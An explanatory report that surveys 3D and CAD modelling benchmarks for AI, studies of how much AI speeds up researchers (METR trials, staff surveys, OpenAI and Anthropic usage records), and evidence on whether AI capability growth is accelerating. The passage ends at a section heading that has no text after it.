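In a 3D modelling test, an AI has to produce an object or a whole scene from a written description, a picture or an engineering drawing, usually by writing code. Artists and animators use Blender, a free program that can run Python scripts. Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores a part's exact dimensions and the steps used to build it, so that someone can later widen a hole without redrawing the part. CadQuery and OpenSCAD generate CAD parts from code. An AI could also operate Blender or CAD software through the screen, as people do, but the main tests so far rely on code.

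AI R&D hardly needs 3D modelling, so, like unfamiliar games, it can help show whether AI progress is spreading beyond the work that companies care about most. It also requires things that ordinary coding does not. A program that builds a chair can run without errors and still put the legs on top of the seat. To fix that, the AI has to render the chair, see what is wrong and work out which line of code to change. Sizes matter too, because a 10 mm shaft won't fit into a 9.9 mm hole, even if it looks right in the picture.

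### How to score a shape

The simplest measure is the share of programs that run and produce a valid solid. It is a weak test of quality because a plain cube passes whatever the request was, and strong models already score close to the maximum. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced valid code 100% of the time on four datasets when allowed repeated attempts.

The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the volume that two shapes share with the volume they cover together:

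IoU = volume(*A* ∩ *B*) / volume(*A* ∪ *B*)

Suppose the target is a cube with sides of length 1, and the model builds the same cube 0.25 too far to the right. The cubes share a volume of 0.75 and together cover 1.25, so the score is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, compared with 1 for identical shapes.

IoU barely registers small features. If a model omits a 5 mm hole that should run through a 100 mm cube, it still scores 0.998, although nobody could bolt the part to anything. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hex-head bolt that GPT-5.3 drew with the correct body but no thread, and notes that such a part looks right but fails when measured.

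Chamfer distance compares surfaces instead. The scorer scatters points over both shapes, finds the nearest point on the other shape for each one, and averages the squared distances. For point sets *P* and *Q*, *StepCAD* (2026) defines it as

CD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × [mean over *p* in *P* of min ‖*p* − *q*‖² + mean over *q* in *Q* of min ‖*q* − *p*‖²]

where each minimum is over all the points of the other set. Zero is perfect. If every point is 2 mm from the nearest point on the other shape, the distance is 4 mm².

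Researchers often resize the shapes before comparing them. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) scales every model to fit a box of the same size, so an otherwise correct part that is twice as big as requested would get a perfect Chamfer score. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) also tries 24 rotations and keeps the best match, which fairly credits the right object facing the wrong way but hides the orientation error. These choices change the numbers so much that Chamfer distances from different papers are rarely comparable.

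Some tests, including Text2CAD-Bench, calculate IoU and Chamfer distance only for valid shapes. A model that produces invalid shapes for every difficult part can therefore look more accurate than one that produces valid shapes for all of them but gets some slightly wrong.

People can also vote for the better of two results, which helps when a request has many good answers. On the website MC-Bench, visitors choose between two Minecraft structures that different models built from the same prompt. Votes only rank models against one another. Voters can also miss a serious fault if they see an object from only one side. For example, GPT-6 Astra once made a scene of two people inspecting a soybean field, but the people vanished when viewed from the side.

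### The main tests and their scores

That scene comes from *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave thirteen models 223 realistic requests, such as renovation proposals and classroom models. AI judges checked each Blender project against about 12 yes-or-no requirements and rated its visual quality. GPT-6 Astra came first with 79.9 out of 100 but met every requirement on only 42.2% of tasks.

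Astra met about 87% of the requirements. If its misses had been random, only about a fifth of its projects would have been perfect. The actual share was higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. It had more trouble with characters, animals and physical simulations than with manufactured objects.

*BlenderGym* (Gu, Huang and Je, 2025), an earlier Blender test, gives a sense of how much models have improved. It tested models on 245 pairs of scenes, asking them to edit the code for the first scene in each pair so that the scene matched the second, for example by moving an object or changing the lighting. Even the best system struggled with edits that people who know Blender find fairly easy.

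*Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond still scenes. In 15 of its 145 tasks, the agent uses the game software Unreal Engine to build a world that a player can walk around. Individual mechanisms mostly worked, with an average score of 83 out of 100 across all the models, but scores fell to 21 for whether moving parts had room to move and 30 for whether a player could complete a whole activity. GPT-6 Astra, which finished second to GPT-6.1 Sol, also helped grade the objects and scenes, though without being told which model had made each one.

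CAD tests are stricter about dimensions. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) requires an editable FreeCAD file and gives no credit for volume if the part is off by 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% overall and 85% on the 40 tasks that start from an engineering drawing, so it averaged about 45% on the 60 that start from text. Part of the difficulty may be keeping track of many dimensions. One text task lists 86 for a single plate, and each earns credit only if the grader can find it in the file.

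The Furniture Assembly Benchmark, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests spatial ability without any 3D modelling. An AI model gets the manual for a piece of IKEA furniture and a photo of someone's half-finished attempt, and has to find any mistake. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini : lequel repère le mieux les erreurs de montage IKEA ?*, the best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026. The test has only 60 photos, so Astra's ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 could be luck, but the rise from 28% is too large to be.

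| Test | Task | Number of tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderWorld, October 2026 | Blender projects from realistic requests | 223 | 79.9 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra |
| Frontier3DBench, November 2026 | Objects, scenes and playable worlds | 145 | 66.0 out of 100, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Parametric CAD Bench v3, September 2026 | Editable machine parts | 100 | 61.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| BenchCAD 2.1, November 2026 | Parts, assemblies and circuit boards | 100 | 0.835 in Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 |
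| Furniture Assembly Benchmark, September 2026 | Finding assembly mistakes in photos | 60 | 80%, GPT-6 Astra |

Few of these tests come with a human score. The closest substitute is a study of CAD editing at the software company Autodesk, in which McCarthy and Perrett (2026) used requests from professional designers. They concluded in July that leading models were improving but still far below the level of a human designer. Editing is most of what CAD users do, so this is a more useful test than asking a model to build a bracket from scratch. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

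### Is it just another coding test?

The best coding models are broadly the best at 3D modelling too, as expected when the answer is a program, but coding skill does not explain most of the differences between models. On Frontier3DBench, all eleven models scored between 76 and 84 when building an object from text, but between 37 and 66 when reconstructing one from a single picture. Qwen3.8-Max beat GPT-6 Astra on the text tasks but trailed it by 25 points on the picture tasks. Evidently both could write the code, but Qwen was worse at working out the shape from the picture.

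Zhang and colleagues separated the two skills more directly by giving models either a part's code or pictures of it and asking the same questions. The best models scored about 0.84 with the code and 0.59 with the pictures. The score with a blank picture was 0.38, so the pictures helped much less than the code did. Those models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

A model's spatial ability can also lag behind its other abilities. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, was about seven months behind the leaders at spotting furniture mistakes, compared with 4.4 months on general capability.

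Looking at the result more often is not enough to fix this, because a model also has to recognise what is wrong and know how to change it. On BlenderWorld, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro inspected its work 34 times per task and scored 51, while Astra did so 15 times and scored 80.

### What training on parts can do

CAD is easy to train on because a computer can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with their own benchmark of 17,900 programs for 106 families of parts, such as gears, springs and drill bits. They trained a small Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, using a reward based mostly on intersection over union (IoU). The trained model scored 0.76 at turning pictures into CAD code, while the best general-purpose model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.32.

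They then trained another copy without ten of the families. It reached an IoU of 0.76 on the families it was trained on, but only 0.46 on the ten left out. The model that had been trained on those ten scored 0.76 on them, so they were not unusually hard. A high score on this benchmark can therefore come from training on particular families of parts.

*CADBench* (2026) found that specialised CAD models were more accurate than general-purpose models on clean inputs but often did much worse on noisy or unfamiliar ones, where general-purpose models held up better. Specialised models still had an advantage in October, when *CAD-WAM* (2026) reported an average Chamfer distance of 1.14 for its own text-to-CAD model and 1.75 for the best general-purpose model in a comparison that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

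AI companies pay attention to these scores. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June, includes results from the company's own version of BenchCAD. Stevenson (2026) reports in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that models were approaching 100% on the original benchmark by September. A company that tracks a score has a reason to raise it, although measuring a skill does not mean the company trains its models on it.

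### Fable 5.2's sudden improvement

A harder version of BenchCAD, with assemblies and engineering drawings, followed in October. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that, on the 2.1 release, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 and Fable 5.2 scored 0.835, both in Claude Code. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 in the benchmark's standard harness, so Claude Code raised its score, but it cannot explain the gain from 5.1 to 5.2 because both models used it.

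Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware* reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement to better geometric reasoning. Earlier models rarely checked their own work, and produced many circuit boards that were 95% complete but useless. Fable 5.2 detected when a layout was failing and changed course without being told. It designed three working devices, including a speakerphone, with circuits that needed no corrections. If better self-checking explains the gain, it should carry over to other kinds of work, because almost all work benefits from checking a plan and abandoning it when it fails, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did very badly.

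Targeted training may also explain the jump. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) says that the company began working with Diode Computers, a circuit-board manufacturer, a little over a year earlier to train Claude on simple electronics tasks. BenchCAD 2.1 includes wiring circuit boards. This does not show that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on machine parts, but it means the jump is not clear evidence of a skill improving without targeted training.

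BlenderWorld offers better evidence of general progress because, like DiG-bench, it came out after the models it tested. Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement on 5% of its tasks and Opus 5 on 26%. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 16% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 42% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the same order on both BlenderWorld and ARC-AGI-3, which have almost nothing in common. These results are consistent with broad improvement, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the companies may have trained on other Blender tasks.

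A sudden gain without any 3D training would be even stronger evidence. It would suggest that a company had improved something general, such as spatial reasoning or self-correction, while working on other things. 3D modelling by code is close to the programming that companies train on, so the gain should also appear when the model works through the screen or judges photographs. Fable 5.1 already scores 70% on the furniture test, which leaves limited room for Fable 5.2 to improve. Running both models on BlenderWorld would be more informative, because even the best model there misses at least one requirement on more than half of the tasks.

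## Measurements of how much AI helps researchers at work

Measuring how much AI helps researchers takes evidence about people doing their jobs, because benchmarks measure what AI can do alone on tasks chosen for a test. METR has run controlled trials with programmers, several organisations have asked staff for their own estimates, and AI companies have begun to publish records of what their agents do.

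### Working with and without AI

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but many of them used artificial tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a controlled trial that METR ran with real tasks between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, such as jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, so an average difference in time between the two groups of tasks should be due to the AI.

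According to Fortune, the developers expected AI to speed them up. But across 246 tasks, they took 19% longer when they could use it. On average, their estimates of the time AI saved were about 40 percentage points too high, so they must have believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and these developers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain than most people. Their misjudgement matters more today because much of the later evidence on uplift consists of people's own estimates.

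METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
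| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than it measured, because the trial had lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, so METR's data missed those tenfold savings. Another developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

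Coding agents also made it harder to record how long each task took, because developers could work on something else while an agent ran. The trial assigned AI to one task at a time, so it could not measure the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR has considered shorter, better-paid trials and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even fewer of them would sign up. All of these designs get more expensive as AI improves, because the comparison group has to do more and more work without AI that could have been done faster with it.

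### What people say about themselves

Surveys are cheaper, and AI companies can run them on their own staff. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable across three wordings of the question.

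Gains in speed and value differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the dashboard may hardly benefit the project. The value figure matters more for recursive self-improvement, because faster work contributes to it only if that work helps produce better models.

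Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. It was confident that the two whose published work it could inspect had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

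Respondents also estimated that AI had already been making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people with different jobs, so both results could be correct. But only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed took the survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

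Anthropic's staff polls on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. Its March 2026 poll had 130, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some work, such as dashboards, that they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In another 2026 poll, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive.

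### How a fourfold gain can shrink

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what would follow if the claim in its title were true. Suppose Anthropic could either keep its AI tools or lose them and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. If the company would value the two options equally, AI has given it what the post calls a fourfold "serial labor acceleration".

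A true fourfold gain would alarm the post's author. By the post's rough arithmetic, it would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast as without AI help and move the author's median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely and guessed about 1.55 instead, but admits that this guess is no better measured than Anthropic's. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle the question, because by October the company had stronger models than Mythos Preview.

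By the same arithmetic, if the claimed 12-fold speedup held for everyone at Anthropic, progress would be almost three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. The poll covered only users of the best model, so the company-wide speedup could be lower. But some respondents probably also overestimated their speedup or answered a looser question than the one asked.

An invented example shows how the wording can matter. A researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on meetings, reading and planning, which AI doesn't speed up. She spends the other 20 hours directing agents, which do work that would have taken her 140 hours by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a fourfold gain. But if 100 of the 140 hours were for extras she would never have done herself, the work she needed would have taken 60 hours without AI, and her uplift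 is only 1.5.

Work that would not have happened without AI probably makes up a smaller share than that. An internal Anthropic survey found that it was 27% of Claude-assisted work. For one METR employee, it made up about 47% of the estimated human time in a small sample of completed coding tasks. Subtracting those shares from a fourfold gain leaves gains of 2.9 and 2.1 times. Some other factor, such as the kind of misjudgement METR found in its first trial, would be needed to explain Redwood's lower figure of 1.55.

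*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, rather than asking them for a multiplier. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, each gets about 1.7 times as much done, which is within METR's range for value and close to Redwood's guess. However, the question was hypothetical, and a team without frontier agents might still have older ones.

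In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The poll's comparison closely resembles the one in OpenAI's definition of "High" capability at AI self-improvement. The margin is striking, even though the group was small and was answering its employer's question.

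### Counting code

Records of work don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports in an article that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the article, the baseline for the eightfold increase is the whole period from 2021 to 2025. The two comparisons can't both be exact, because output was already rising in 2025.

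Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code are a poor measure because a good engineer sometimes solves a problem by deleting them. More code also creates more work for reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records that the firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers at many companies. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster.

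Anthropic's code may be better. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though some disagreed. Claude also reviews every proposed change to the company's code. In Anthropic's test on old code, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Counting hours saved can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to them for four years, so Claude did not free up four years of staff time for other research.

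METR (2026) tried to measure time savings from records instead of memory. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent typing to Claude. The savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person at the top of the range ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

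METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on uplift because they leave out whatever people did without Claude, such as meetings, and because the language model's estimates were high. When METR asked several of the staff to estimate their own time savings, every answer was lower than the model's.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

Most of these records concern engineering. To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

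It is easier to improve on a researcher's mistakes than on their normal work. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that overruled researchers at every step would therefore have replaced many good decisions with worse ones. The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same situations, but it still depends on one Claude model's rating of another.

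Claude did much better on a project with a clear score. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much they closed the gap between the results of poor supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97% overstates how much Anthropic gained from it.

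### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of any AI company, in reports from September and November 2026. Its researchers' use of agents grew very quickly. The table shows daily spending per researcher at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be more than the agents cost OpenAI to run.

| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
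| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Between May and October, agent running time rose from about half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day to 5.7 workdays. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports an even larger increase, with the output a typical research employee gets from agents rising 124-fold since December. All of these figures measure how much AI the researchers used, and they would rise just as fast if half the output were useless.

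OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though it had far more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer questions in a main technical-support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. These changes are harder to explain by computing power. Agents had apparently taken over much of the troubleshooting.

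Success rates are more informative than usage. OpenAI estimates how long each research task would take a person and whether the agent completed it alone. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, in addition to the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The rates vary widely by type of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks.

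| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models | 25% |

The low score for inference code is surprising because Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at such work on Singularity-Bench. But Claude wrote new software for a single goal, while an OpenAI agent has to change a large existing system without breaking whatever depends on it, which may be harder even when the change is small. The models also differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

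An average success rate depends on what people ask for. Suppose half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for inference code. At OpenAI's success rates for these tasks, agents would complete 52% of the requests. If researchers then learned to send four monitoring requests for every inference code request, the average would reach 68% even if the model hadn't improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in its success rate. The rise could also understate the model's improvement, if researchers have started to trust agents with harder tasks of the same length.

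OpenAI asked researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety researchers still credited people with every idea they named. So AI still contributes mostly labour to OpenAI's research, with the first signs that it is also contributing ideas in pretraining.

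In October, Google published a chart of success by task length, covering a single period, alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic. The companies use different models, and one may be ahead, but they may also disagree about how large an acceleration must be to count as significant. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found Google's report frustrating because it often gave results without enough information to interpret them.

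### Nine minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the OpenAI and Google records to test the benchmark time horizon. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). Naam thinks the gap is growing because the horizon for real work at OpenAI has risen much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

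The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in AI's favour. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for requests that fail because they are ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool breaks.

A rough check is to fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges. The last two rows exclude some requests that are assumed to fail whatever their length.

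| Month | Requests assumed impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | None | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October | 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| October | 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The October result with no allowance for impossible requests is the same as Naam's adjusted figure, so the adjustment was certainly not excessive. The 80% column is much less reliable than the 50% column because it extrapolates a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But Naam's main point holds, because even if a fifth of all requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be about a twelfth of the nine hours that benchmarks imply.

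The size of the gap and the apparent rate of progress both depend heavily on the 80% threshold, though. At 50%, the real-work horizon in October was about 2.2 hours, while METR's figure for the best public models a month later was up to 27 hours, 12 times as long. Between March and October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. If the curve is roughly right, OpenAI's agents learned to finish much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That supports Marcus's complaint about reliability more than the idea that progress has been slow.

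Some of the remaining gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert who is ten times as fast, that difference could account for nearly all of the 12-fold gap at 50% and shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. However, in METR's transcript study, the language model's estimates of human time were usually too high, though typically within a factor of two or three of people's. If OpenAI's automatic estimates are also too high, its agents are succeeding on even shorter tasks than Naam thinks.

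The choice of tasks also biases the results in both directions. Researchers send agents requests too vague for any benchmark, and sometimes change their minds halfway, which makes the agents look worse. But people mostly use AI where they expect it to work, so the agents' success rate would probably fall if they had to attempt everything a researcher does in a week.

In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's records appear to contradict Naam's, but they group tasks by how open-ended they are, not by length, so many of these tasks may be short. A Claude model also decides which sessions succeeded. Nobody can place Anthropic's agents on Naam's chart until Anthropic publishes success rates by task length.

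A better reply to Naam is that an agent can be useful without being right 80% of the time. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention counts as evidence against the agent's ability to work alone, but the researcher may still have saved most of a day.

How much time an unreliable agent saves depends largely on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task at which it succeeds 46% of the time, and does the task by hand whenever it fails. If writing the request and checking the result take 15 minutes, the task takes just under 1.9 hours on average, which is 1.6 times as fast as doing it by hand. If they take an hour, the average rises to 2.6 hours and the speedup falls to about 1.15 times. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes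 that need a lot of correction.

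## Whether models as a whole are improving faster

If researchers are working faster, better models should arrive sooner. The direct way to check is to score each new model and see whether scores have begun to rise faster. A single benchmark usually saturates too soon to show this, so Epoch AI and Anthropic combine many benchmarks into a capability index.

### How an index puts models on one scale

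The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of maths questions that works in the same way:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty and *a* is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the slope sets how quickly its chances improve as its ability rises above that point. METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. To build an index, a computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

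The next table is an invented example with two benchmarks. The older one has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, and the newer one has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score on the older benchmark | Score on the newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 5% |
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 73% |

The newer benchmark shows that progress continued after 140, although the older one alone would suggest that it had nearly stopped. Connecting the two scales requires running some models on both benchmarks, but not every model on every benchmark.

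The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to both throughout would not change its result. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

If a company improves its models at a constant pace, their scores form a straight line over time. One unusually good model can shift the line upwards without making it steeper. If AI is speeding up research, the line should get steeper, with each later year bringing more points than the years before. A loop like the one Good described would keep making it steeper.

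Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that one more point on an AI scale may not always mean the same amount of improvement. Each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, but nobody knows whether it always adds the same amount of useful ability. A doubled slope is therefore good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that useful ability is growing twice as fast.

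### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI checked this finding on four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, the maths index, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It then measured how well each curve predicted the next six months of results, added the next result to the data and repeated the test.

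On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Only about a year of its data comes from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

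AI agents could hardly do research in 2024, so the doubling in the speed of progress that year evidently didn't require recursive self-improvement. Anyone who attributes a later doubling to AI would need to explain why it differs from the one in 2024.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for a later doubling in its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal records of training, computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not use the models themselves.

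METR knew three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. They matter because a company's best model may help its researchers for months before the public hears of it, and may never be released. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR used the date when most of the company's employees could start using them.

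METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI combines the company's internal benchmarks with public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
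| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's analyses with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row shows that the choice of method matters at least as much. To convert a rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark into index points, METR has to assume how much harder the remaining tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At the low end of the range in the third row, the acceleration almost disappears.

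Most of the team still settled on a doubling because they had other evidence, much of it secret. Anthropic's researchers also told METR how AI had changed their work. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. METR gave little weight to the poll in which staff felt about 12 times as productive.

METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

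METR also looked for bottlenecks likely to stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, but found no clear ones. This is one of its less certain findings, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too low or too high. The true acceleration could be larger because some growth rates had recently risen again and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' practical usefulness. It could be smaller if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

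### What Anthropic removed

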